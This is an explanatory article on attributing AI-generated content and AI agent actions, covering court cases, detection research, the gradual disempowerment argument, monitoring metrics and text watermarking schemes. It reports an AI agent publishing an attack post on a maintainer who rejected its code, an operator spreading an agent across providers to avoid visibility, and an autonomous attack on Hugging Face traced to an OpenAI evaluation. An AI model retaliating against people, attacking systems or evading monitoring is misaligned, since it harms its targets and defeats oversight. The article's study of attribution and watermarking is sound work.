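# Attributing AI outputs and AI activity so that the economy and society stay monitorable

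## What does it mean to attribute an AI output or action?

Attributing an output or action to artificial intelligence (AI) means establishing that an AI system produced the output or took the action, and identifying the model, operator or person responsible. Outputs are texts, images, recordings, videos and code that an AI model made wholly or partly. Actions include sending a message, running a program and placing an order. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review of the science, links the need for attribution to the spread of systems that buy things, send e-mails and run code on their own. When such a system does harm, investigators have to work out which system acted and who authorised it. Attribution also affects whether a whole market or branch of culture is monitorable, meaning that outsiders with a legitimate interest can find out what happens in it, who does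 it and how much of it there is, soon enough to act.

Suppose an online kitchenware shop receives an order for forty kettles, an e-mail complaining about a cracked lid, and a five-star review of a toaster. Each may come from a person, an AI system, or the two together, and the shop has only the data that reached its servers. The order came with a customer account, a delivery address, a payment and some technical data about the browser. The complaint consists of a text and a return address, and the review consists of a text and a screen name.

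Suppose a hotel needs kettles and hires a purchasing firm, which leaves the buying to an AI agent, a system that takes actions with little supervision. The agent is built around a model, a trained program that turns an input into an output, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude. A model alone cannot buy a kettle, so the firm has connected it to a browser, a memory and a control loop that feeds the result of each step back into the model. The firm may run a dozen copies of the agent, one for each client. Each running copy, with its own user, history and tools, is an agent instance. The company that supplies or hosts the model is the provider. The purchasing firm, which set the agent running, is the operator, and the hotel, on whose behalf the agent buys, is the principal. Someone who asks a shopping assistant to buy them a kettle is both operator and principal.

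*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "deployer" for the company that runs an AI system and serves it to users, whereas EU law applies the word to anyone who uses an AI system professionally.

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a real version of the kettle order. Perplexity's Comet browser contains an assistant that shops at the user's direction. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for the next step, while the user's own browser exchanges data with Amazon. Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity had declined to send a distinctive user-agent string, the label that identifies a browser or program to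 a website, so Amazon could not easily identify the assistant and block it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026), Amazon complained that Perplexity failed to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person.

### Four questions

The shop can ask four things about the order, the complaint or the review. They usually get harder to answer as the list goes on:

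1. Was an AI involved?
2. Which model was it?
3. Which account or operator set it to work?
4. Which person or company answers for it in law?

Knowing that an AI did something does not establish which model it used or who was running it. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) thought the contribution was clearly AI-generated, and noticed that the profile carried a string of crustacean emoji, which users of the agent program OpenClaw favour. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the request, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. Few people doubted that an AI was at work, and the GitHub account was public. The operator later made an anonymous statement, which The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source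 developer* dates to the middle of the month. According to the account of events that Shambaugh reproduces in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator had switched between several models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Outsiders could therefore identify the agent and its GitHub account, but not the model or the operator.

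Knowing the model does not reveal the user either. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household whose AI agents, asked to speed up the internet connection, quietly use the networks of neighbours, including a defence contractor. The logs show an agent that identifies itself as a particular build of Claude. That name leads to Anthropic, which almost certainly gave no such order. The instructions could have come through the household's smart speaker or from an outside network-mapping service, and another agent might be impersonating Claude. Similarly, a shop could use a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that a provider places in an output when the model generates it, to learn whose model wrote the toaster review, but not who the reviewer was. The name of a model family also narrows the search very little, because almost all of the 30 prominent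 agents documented in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

Finding the account is a further step, and it may not identify a person. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) defines "agent attribution" as determining, from an observed interaction, the operator responsible for deploying the agent. In practice, its method leads to an account in the provider's logs. An authority would then need legal process to obtain the account holder's details. The account may belong to a company with hundreds of employees, be registered under a false name, or have been used by someone with a stolen password.

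Even when every party is known, courts still have to decide which one took an action. In the Amazon case, everyone knew who had built the assistant, but the parties disputed who had "accessed" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute. A district court sided with Amazon in March 2026 and barred Comet from the store. On August 4 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted that injunction. It held that the user had accessed the site and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on September 10.

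The holding is narrow. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, and they relied on the fact that its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Ropes & Gray point out that the result could be different for an agent that runs in a provider's data centre and contacts the shop from there. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting under McCarthy's article, expects courts to look more closely at how much the software company helps its users, and to treat the company as the legally relevant actor once its help passes some still undefined line. If he is right, who is responsible for an order may depend on technical details that the shop cannot observe.

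Contract law has a simpler rule available in UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a template for national legislation from the UN's trade law commission. The UN General Assembly addressed the model law in a resolution of December 4, 2024. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract attribute an automated system's action by whatever procedure they have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome is not a ground for denying that attribution. If the purchasing agent ordered four hundred kettles instead of forty, the order would still count as the act of whoever used the agent to buy. Other rules determine whether that party must pay for all four hundred, because Article 7 does not cover the legal consequences of attribution.

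The article also shows that the four questions need not be answered in order. The shop can know from the account and the payment who is buying the kettles without knowing whether a person or a program clicked the button. This is a problem for the shop's security staff. According to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), an agent that logs in with a customer's valid password and carries no identifying data looks exactly like a malicious bot. The paper proposes that agents declare themselves and show that somebody has authorised them, by default without naming that person. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) also separates visibility from responsibility. It argues that, for actions with legal consequences such as fraud and breach of contract, watching what agents do assigns no legal responsibility unless there is also a reliable way, available only through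 due process, to trace the action to a definite legal principal.

Arbel and colleagues think that tying every AI action to a human, which they call "thin" identity, will not be enough. They also want "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the agent itself. They argue that operators cannot foresee or check every decision an agent makes, just as a retailer cannot prevent every crime by an employee. They quote the legal scholar Jack Balkin for the opposing view, that the law need only allocate rights and duties among human beings. Thick identity is more speculative than thin identity because it requires agents whose goals are stable enough for a penalty to change what they do. The shop can settle a refund without thick identity, but it faces some of the same difficulty when it counts reviewers. If twelve instances of one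 agent each post a review of the toaster, the shop should sensibly count them as one reviewer.

### Degrees of AI involvement

AI involvement is a matter of degree. A customer who complains to a shop about a cracked lid may have used a spelling checker, asked a chatbot to make the complaint more polite, or given a chatbot three facts and sent the result unread. At the other extreme, an AI agent with access to a mailbox writes and sends complaints that no person has seen. A shop that discarded all "AI-written" mail would throw away genuine complaints along with invented ones.

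Researchers on text detection have begun to replace the yes-or-no answer with more detailed ones. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) uses four classes: human-written, low AI involvement, high AI involvement and fully AI-generated. The researchers set the threshold between low and high involvement, and the share of texts in each of those two classes depends on where they set it. A single label for a whole text also hides which parts the AI wrote or edited. In the complaint, it matters a good deal whether the chatbot supplied the greeting or the description of the damage. *MixDetect* (2026) criticizes both two-class and three-class detectors for hiding this information and proposes locating AI editing word by word.

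Edited text is hard to place between human and machine writing. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) describes a classifier trained on 14 features of style to separate human, AI-edited and AI-generated texts. It recognised 89.2% of the fully generated texts, but it classified 31.9% of the AI-edited ones as human and only 5.5% as fully generated, so a survey that relied on it would miss much of the editing. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a review of earlier experiments, reports that machine text is harder to detect after human experts edit it. It also cites a collection of 1,445 texts that people and a model wrote together. In almost half of them, the author changed every three sentences or fewer on average. Editing can bring a text closer to its human author's writing and still leave it measurably machine-like, so the verdict depends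 on which of the two the tester measures.

AI involvement in an action is also a matter of degree. Staufer and colleagues use a scale of autonomy with five levels. At level 1 the user directs the work and makes the decisions, and at level 2 the user and agent plan and carry it out together. The user acts as a consultant at level 3 and only approves at level 4. At level 5 the agent works alone while the user at most observes. They place Perplexity's Comet at levels 4 to 5. They place HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build their own agents, at levels 1 to 3 while an employee designs the agent and at level 5 once the agent starts automatically. Knowing which product was used is therefore not enough to tell how much a person was involved in a given action.

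Shambaugh tried to estimate this for the blog post against him. He gave a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published it without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He adds that the exact answer makes little difference to the targets, since easy, hard-to-trace harassment is now possible either way. The answer does matter a lot for deciding how much blame the operator deserves.

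Data attribution is a different line of research, despite the similar name. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) defines it as acknowledging that a model in some way used a certain work to produce an output. If the toaster review borrows from a magazine's product test, data attribution would identify the magazine, whereas attribution in the sense used here identifies whoever had the review written.

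### Where the evidence comes from

Some evidence exists only because somebody prepared it in advance. Examples include watermarks and signed metadata, which is information that travels with a file and is protected by a cryptographic signature. As Chan and colleagues explain, agent identifiers, the labels an agent presents to those it deals with, extend this idea from texts and images to everything an agent does, including its requests to outside services. All such marks depend on cooperation, and Staufer and colleagues found little of it at the end of 2025. For 21 of the 30 agents they studied, they found no documented practice of disclosing by default that an AI is at work. Seven agents had published stable user-agent strings and network addresses that websites could use to recognise them, while six used strings resembling those of an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its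 requests cryptographically. A shop that received a signed order could check the signature and be sure that the order came through ChatGPT Agent, but not which of OpenAI's customers had sent it.

Investigators can examine traces in the item itself without anyone's cooperation. Shambaugh noticed that the agent's posts used plain apostrophes and the operator's statement used curly ones, which suggested that the operator had written the statement in a word processor. The statement also had spelling mistakes and a wandering style, whereas the agent's posts were full of headings and lists. The agent had published successive posts of about a thousand words faster than a person could have researched and written them. Such traces are decent evidence of whether an AI wrote something, but they rarely reveal the operator's name, and a careful operator can fake much of this evidence.

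Names are mostly in records, and no single company holds all the records. A provider that runs an agent can in principle see all its inputs and outputs but, as Chan and colleagues note, may choose not to store them to protect privacy. The shop sees only what touches its own service. When the operator runs the agent and only rents the model, the provider sees calls to the model from a known account, but not what the agent then did in the world. The shop's payment firm may know who paid for the kettles, because banking rules tie transactions to identifiable people, but not who or what placed the order. Participants in a workshop summarised in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) observed that login systems and activity logs are built on the assumption that an identifiable human is behind every online action. If an agent uses its user's login,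 its actions can therefore be recorded as the user's, even if the user never saw them.

Different organizations can hold the records needed to trace an AI's actions, as an incident in 2026 showed. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and contained an autonomous attack on its systems and began reconstructing the attacker's actions. Meanwhile, OpenAI had noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations, which was the source of the attack. According to Chocron and colleagues, the origin became clear only when the two investigations connected, because Hugging Face had no standard way to tell from the attack traffic that it should contact OpenAI.

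## Why would society need to know what AI produced or did?

A kitchenware shop reads its reviews to decide which toasters to reorder, a council uses complaints to find out which bin rounds are failing, and a broadcaster uses audience figures to decide what to commission. Prices, wages and votes guide economies and governments. Those who read these signals usually assume that people spent time, money or effort producing them. AI can now produce many of them with almost none of that. If nobody can tell which ones come from AI, the signals mislead the institutions that depend on them, and people could lose influence over those institutions without noticing. Good evidence shows that easily produced AI output weakens some signals, but the claim about an unnoticed loss of influence rests mostly on theory.

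### Signals and the people behind them

The best measurements come from job applications. Employers can learn about a candidate from a carefully written application because writing one takes effort, which able candidates find easier or more worthwhile. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com, where workers compete for coding jobs by naming a price and writing a short proposal. They scored how closely each proposal matched the job post. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value a high score, since it predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After language models spread, the score stopped predicting this, and employers became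 much less willing to pay extra for a tailored proposal.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market with the written signal removed. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. The effect is large partly because the other information on a worker's profile explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, by their estimate.

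Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform after it gave some workers an AI writing tool in April 2023. Employers could not see who had used it. The correlation between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and it also fell for letters written without the tool. Workers who wrote their own letters therefore got less credit for them. Employers gave more weight to reputation scores instead, which may make it harder for newcomers to find work. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages during the months they studied, so the damage to the market as a whole may be smaller than the simulation suggests.

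Telling employers about AI use can restore some of the signal's value. In *Labor market signals* (2026), recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models valued good human-written letters more. The economist Bo Cowgill, discussing a forthcoming paper in the podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, says that AI writing tools blur differences between candidates under some conditions but make skill easier to see under others.

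Public consultations are easier to distort, because officials may just count the answers. The UK government received 118,756 responses when it consulted on tobacco and vaping in October 2023. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses*, officials found that 90,835 of them had arrived at high frequency from a small cluster of internet addresses, with heavily duplicated wording. All but two of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. The health department excluded them, and 79.6% of the valid responses supported the restrictions. If the department had included them, support would have appeared to be about 19%, assuming everyone answered that question.

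IBTimes UK attributes the false responses to AI, but Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026) also quotes the researchers' broader description, "automated interference". A simple script would produce duplicated text from a few addresses without any language model. The researchers could not establish who organised the campaign. Officials still knew enough to correct the count, because they only had to separate genuine respondents from the rest.

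Complaints are harder to interpret. In Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, the head of an association of council lawyers says that complaints used to run to about two pages and are now mostly around ten times as long. A caseworker for a member of parliament estimates that half of her office's e-mails involve AI. Transport for London received 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, a record, though only 5% above the previous peak. The effort of writing a complaint used to filter out spurious ones, as TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* points out. It presumably also deterred people who had good grievances but wrote badly. A rise in complaints could therefore mean that services have got worse, that people complain about smaller things, or that more people can make themselves heard. Knowing how many complaints involved AI would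 help a council choose between these explanations, but the council would still have to look into the grievances.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control of its future through many small decisions to use AI, each sensible on its own, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

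Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states currently serve human interests fairly well, and they give two reasons. People control these systems explicitly when they vote, choose what to buy, go on strike or pass a law. They also have implicit control, because these systems cannot work without people. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing, even if it would prefer not to. Kulveit and colleagues think the importance of implicit control is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

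People get most of their money through work and spend it on what they want. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI does the work instead, wages shrink and people lose power as consumers. Firms also hand decisions about hiring, suppliers and investment to AI, because competitors that do so move faster. GDP could still grow quickly, and many people might become richer in absolute terms, so the usual indicators would give no warning.

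The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas, songs and customs have always needed people to copy them, and communities with very destructive customs have tended to fail, which ended those customs too. AI systems can now create, choose and pass on cultural material. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and users found that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

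States depend on citizens for revenue and to serve as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar income and can give its citizens less attention. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI for guidance on which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means.

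Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not correct one another. If a government taxed AI profits and distributed the money, for example, citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on their taxes. Companies that profit from replacing workers could also use their money to influence law and public opinion. If all these systems drift in the same direction, they conclude, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case unable to meet their basic needs.

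This is an argument about incentives, supported by historical parallels, and many of its steps could fail. A commenter in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* thinks a few people, or AI systems with bad goals, are more likely to gain power than humanity as a whole is to lose it in the way the paper describes. To detect power concentrating in a few companies, outsiders would need to know who operates the AI systems as well as how much work the systems do.

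### What the proposed metrics presuppose

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence with a set of indicators for each system. Measuring most of these indicators would first require attributing outputs or actions to AI.

| Proposed metric | What somebody must establish | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| AI share of GDP | How much of the value came from AI, as distinct from human labour and other capital | Company accounts and records of AI use |
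| Share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI | Who or what actually made the choice | Internal company records |
| Unsupervised AI spending | That an agent started the payment and no person approved it | Payment records and agents' activity logs |
| AI share of widely consumed content | Who or what mainly made each item, and how many people consumed it | Marks in files, detectors and platforms' audience data |
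| Prevalence and depth of human–AI relationships | That one party is an AI, and how much the person relies on it | Surveys and providers' records |
| Role of AI in law, policy and security | Which drafts, rulings and operations AI shaped | Records of public bodies |

To measure AI's share of GDP, statisticians would need a way to split the value of work that people and AI did together, which is difficult. They would not need to know which agent did what. Corporate decisions raise a similar problem. If a director signs a purchase that an AI system recommended, the minutes record it as the director's decision. Somebody has to define when a decision was made "primarily" by AI and apply that definition to each case, and a company that wanted to look cautious could count every decision a person signed as a human one.

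Measuring unsupervised spending requires the most detailed attribution of individual actions. When the hotel's agent buys forty kettles, the payment record shows the hotel's account. The purchase counts as unsupervised spending only if the agent started it and nobody at the hotel or the purchasing firm approved it. As with HubSpot's Breeze, the product's name would not show whether the purchase met these conditions.

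The content metric concerns widely consumed content, so a million songs without listeners should hardly affect it. Analysts must therefore weight each item by its audience, but the audience may include machines. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to make up a growing share of those who consume culture. Analysts counting plays would then need to determine whether the listeners, as well as the songs' creators, were humans or AI systems.

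Other indicators on their list need little or no attribution. Economists already measure labour's share of GDP. The authors suggest using the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law, and researchers can measure that complexity from the text of the statutes. Comparing wealth in AI-heavy and human-centred industries requires only classifying the industries. Even the more demanding metrics require totals, which statisticians can often compile from samples without publishing anyone's name.

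### Accountability, fraud, trade and incidents

Other reasons for attribution are more immediate and do not depend on any forecast about humanity's future. When an AI agent injures or defrauds somebody, a court has to connect the act to a person before it can order compensation. Arbel and colleagues compare this link to the "know your customer" rules in finance, which help investigators detect fraud and money laundering. If agents could pay and receive money without such a link, a fraudster could use an agent to get around these rules.

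Trading partners need the information before anything goes wrong. A shop that accepts an order from the hotel's agent wants to know that the agent has authority to buy and that the hotel will pay. To provide this assurance, Arbel and colleagues propose a type of company that humans own and AI systems run. Every legally valid act of the company would carry a digital certificate. A seller could check the certificate and, if the deal went wrong, would know whose assets it could claim. The proposal would require new legislation, but even a much simpler arrangement would have to let the seller confirm the agent's authority.

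Incident investigators need to identify the system involved as well as its owner. If a company learns only that "a program" placed thousands of wrong orders elsewhere, it cannot tell whether it runs the same model and faces the same danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published by the Singapore AI Safety Institute in July 2026, recommends research on shared incident reporting. The paper, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, points out that competing aircraft manufacturers already pool their accident data.

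The Singapore Consensus treats incident reporting as part of preparing society for failures that developers do not prevent. The same chapter sets out a programme of "AI ecosystem monitoring", which means identifying and tracking AI systems, their data and their effects. The programme covers who uses large amounts of computing power and for what, how people use AI services, and where content and models come from, especially open-weight models, which anyone can download. Providers would also watch for users who misuse a system or may be psychologically harmed by it.

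Part of the programme concerns AI that the public never sees. Developers use their most capable models internally first, including to build new models and check their safety. The contributors want researchers to measure how much of this work is automated, for instance by comparing the amounts of human and AI labour used in research. They also suggest secure technical channels through which outside authorities could track internal uses that meet a regulatory threshold.

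On agents, they write that humans "know little about their actions". They see the most agreement so far on giving agents their own identity credentials, and much less progress on detecting and correcting harmful behaviour. They accept that determined adversaries can get around most monitoring methods, and compare content marks to fingerprints, which criminals can avoid leaving but police still find useful. They think the lack of common standards and adoption is a bigger obstacle for marks and detectors than the technology. The document is an agreed research agenda, so it is evidence of what specialists consider worth building but not of how well it would work.

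### Why not simply hold firms liable?

The law could hold companies responsible for results, whether a person or an AI did the work. A customer who gets an electric shock from a kettle can sue the seller without asking which of them wrote the safety instructions. This approach fits Jack Balkin's view that law only has to allocate duties among human beings, and it would avoid much record-keeping.

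Strict liability works well when the injured party knows whom to sue. In Arbel and colleagues' example of the household whose agents used a defence contractor's network, the possible defendants include the user, several AI developers and an outside mapping service, so a court applying the rule that "the firm" must pay would still have to determine which firm. Strict liability therefore still requires attributing the harm to a responsible party, though it often doesn't require a record of each step the AI took. Arbel and colleagues add that penalising the wrong party does not deter the one responsible.

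Liability also requires an injury and someone to bring a claim. The freelancers whose honest letters lost value could hardly sue competitors for using a writing tool that the platform supplied. AI now makes a larger share of corporate decisions, but that change gives nobody a legal claim. If such changes matter, someone has to observe them by means other than lawsuits.

### Does more AI mean less human influence?

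Accurate adoption figures can still mislead. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, points out that if everybody used AI to write all their code, this would not necessarily disempower them. Many programmers would regard it as a gain. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this problem and list how to distinguish helpful assistance from harmful displacement among the open research questions.

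The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews asking people who use AI in a particular trade whether they feel disempowered. Researchers could test whether people can predict what a system will do. They could also send human overseers some decisions that ought to be rejected and see how many they approve. An overseer who approves everything has formal authority but little influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws the same distinction for a whole civilisation, and adds that dependence on AI does not by itself produce disempowerment.

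A commenter under the post notes that tests with planted errors mostly reveal the failures that testers expect. They can miss cases in which overseers spot a problem but respond too slowly, or don't respond because they fear liability. The objection is right about the metrics, because a high AI share alone should not alarm anyone. But researchers can hardly interview the people who supervise AI purchasing, or test their judgement, until they know which companies have handed purchasing over to AI, and adoption figures help them find those companies.

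### Can anyone act on the knowledge?

Kulveit and colleagues make much of the case against the metrics they propose. They say limits on AI's influence will probably serve mostly as "stopgaps", because companies gain more by evading them as AI becomes more valuable. A country that held back alone might also lose ground to others. Even a precise measure of AI's share of GDP would not change these incentives. Kulveit and colleagues also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

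Information can still change particular decisions if it arrives in time. The UK health department screened its consultation before assessing public opinion. In Southern California, a regional air-quality agency received more than 20,000 comments against rules to phase out gas appliances, and its board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 in 2025. The comments had come through CiviClick, an AI-powered advocacy platform, but its role became widely known only in February 2026, after the vote, as Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) describes.

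Even so, it is unclear how much the comments mattered or how many were false. According to Wilkins, in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative*, the consultant behind the campaign said the platform had made "the ultimate difference", but he said so in a sponsored interview. Planning Magazine reports that the agency contacted about 175 senders. Five replied, and three of them had not written the comments. The agency never definitively concluded that AI had generated the messages. Earlier attribution would have let the board discount forged comments, but opponents of the rules, including the gas utility SoCalGas, also campaigned in other ways.

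People can also respond without knowing what produced each item. The employers on Freelancer.com did this when they turned to reputation scores. This may have hurt new workers, and better attribution might have prevented that.

### Should AI activity be singled out?

Much of the deception in these cases is older than generative AI. Techdirt's *The Patent Troll Lobby Set Up An AI-Powered Comment Creator* (2023) recalls that broadband companies funded millions of fake comments to the US communications regulator about net neutrality, some of them in the names of dead people. According to a Los Angeles Times opinion article, *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), ten San Francisco Bay Area residents said they had never sent the e-mails that a campaign submitted in their names. Forging e-mails would be wrong even if a person wrote them. Conversely, the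 UK information regulator holds that a freedom of information request drafted with AI is still a request and generally expects authorities to answer it.

For a consultation, checking who responds may be the better safeguard. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, suggests letting each citizen "say one thing" (reported in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*). Officials could then ignore how people wrote their answers, but they would have to verify identities, which could discourage genuine respondents and raises privacy concerns.

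In *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) explain why a check on the person may not be enough. They are concerned that AI lets people deliver work they did not produce and may not have read or understood, and lets one person produce far more than before. They do not argue that AI content is worse than human content. Limiting each citizen to one submission deals with the volume, but officials still cannot tell whether the citizen holds the opinion in the text or merely accepted a chatbot's first draft. The limit also would not supply the metrics that Kulveit and colleagues want, which require treating AI as a separate category. The case for singling out AI is strongest where the question is how much people still contribute, and weaker where an institution only needs to know that a real person with a right to be heard endorses a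 message.

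## How can text, images and audio be marked as AI-made?

Providers can hide a watermark in an output, attach signed metadata to the file, or keep a record of everything the model produces, so that people can later check where the output came from. These methods usually identify an unaltered output, though a text must be long enough. They work less well after someone edits or converts the output, and they rarely cover models that people run on their own machines.

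### The green-list watermark

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws one. Often several tokens would do equally well, so a text watermark can change the draw in a way that only somebody with the right key can recognise.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that many later ones build on. In the version with a secret key, the program repeats four steps for every token:

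1. It runs the model on the text so far and gets a score for each token in the vocabulary.
2. It combines the previous token with the key to make a number, and starts a random number generator from that number.
3. It uses the generator to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, for example half and half.
4. It raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount and then draws the next token as usual.

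The split changes with every token, so readers don't see particular words favoured throughout the text. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists for a text and count its green tokens without the model.

A writer who knows nothing of the lists will use a green token about half the time. In a passage of 200 tokens that gives 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7.1. Suppose the detector counts 140. The z-score, which measures how many standard deviations the count lies above the average, is

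z = (140 − 100) / √50 ≈ 5.7.

Chance would produce such a count in roughly one in a hundred million unmarked passages. In general, z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)), where G is the number of green tokens found, T is the length of the text in tokens, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4, at which the detector wrongly flags about three in 100,000 unmarked passages.

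Short texts give weak evidence. If 14 tokens out of 20 are green, the share is the same 70%, but z is only 4/√5 ≈ 1.8, and about one in 17 unmarked passages of that length would score at least that high by chance. At a fixed green share, the score grows with the square root of the length, so a passage that is 70% green needs 100 tokens to reach the threshold, far more than a thirty-word toaster review contains.

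Predictable text is also hard to mark. In one of their tests, Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised the green scores by 2, which multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by e², or about 7.4. If a complaint could equally well call a lid "cracked" or "broken" and only one word is green, the model picks the green one 88% of the time. But if one token has a probability of 99.9% and happens to be red, the model still picks it more than 99% of the time. After "Barack" the next word is nearly always "Obama", whichever list it is on. A stricter version of the scheme, which bans red tokens, needs only 16 tokens to reach the threshold, but it would sometimes make the model avoid the obvious word. Computer code has the same problem, because the first few symbols of a line often determine the rest.

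Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure this freedom of choice with spike entropy, S = Σ pₖ / (1 + c·pₖ), where pₖ is the probability of each token and c depends on the settings. They prove that, with half the vocabulary green and a boost of 2, a text of T tokens will contain at least 0.88 × T × S green tokens on average. When the model has many good options, S is close to 1 and the guaranteed green share approaches 88%. S falls to about 0.57 when the model has only one option, which lowers the guaranteed share to 50%, the same as expected in unmarked text.

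A test of this used about 500 news-style passages, each 200 tokens long, from a small open model. The theorem gave a lower bound of 142 green tokens per passage on average. The actual average was about 160, and the detector found the mark in 98.4% of the passages.

### Tournament sampling

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text also uses a secret key, but it chooses words by a tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. The program combines the most recent text with the key to make a seed, then draws several candidates for the next token from the model's normal choices. In an example from Practical Ecommerce, a sentence could continue with mango, lychee, papaya or durian. The seed determines a score for each candidate, and the program pairs the candidates off. The one with the higher score in each pair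 advances, ties are broken at random, and the winner of the last round becomes the next token.

This leaves a trace because the winning tokens have higher scores on average. Suppose a tournament has only two candidates, and the key gives each token a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin. If the two candidates differ, at least one scores 1 in three cases out of four, so the winners average 0.75. Tokens from a writer without the key average 0.5. A detector with the key scores every token in a text and checks whether the average is too high. When the model is so sure of the next token that both candidates are the same, the average stays at 0.5 and there is no trace, just as the green list has almost no effect on "Obama".

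The green-list scheme makes green tokens more likely than they were under the model's own probabilities. A tournament can avoid this on average, because both candidates are drawn from those probabilities and the secret scores are equally likely to favour either one. Dathathri and colleagues call this setting non-distortionary. SynthID-Text also has a distortionary setting, which makes the mark easier to detect but reduces text quality somewhat.

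To find out whether users would notice the watermark, Dathathri and colleagues collected feedback on nearly 20 million responses from live conversations with Gemini, Google's chatbot. The non-distortionary mark did not make the responses worse. This live test measured quality. Nature Asia reports that the tests of detection used several publicly available models, and that the method adds very little computing. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) cites experiments in which other watermarks made models less useful for later tasks or worse at following instructions.

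### Text marks in use

Google was one of the first large providers to mark text. Anthropic and OpenAI followed in 2026, when an EU duty to mark AI outputs took effect. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models whose text carries a watermark, though for six older ones the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model chooses words. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text. New Atlas' *Claude will now watermark all content generated using its tools* reports that Anthropic applies the mark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region.

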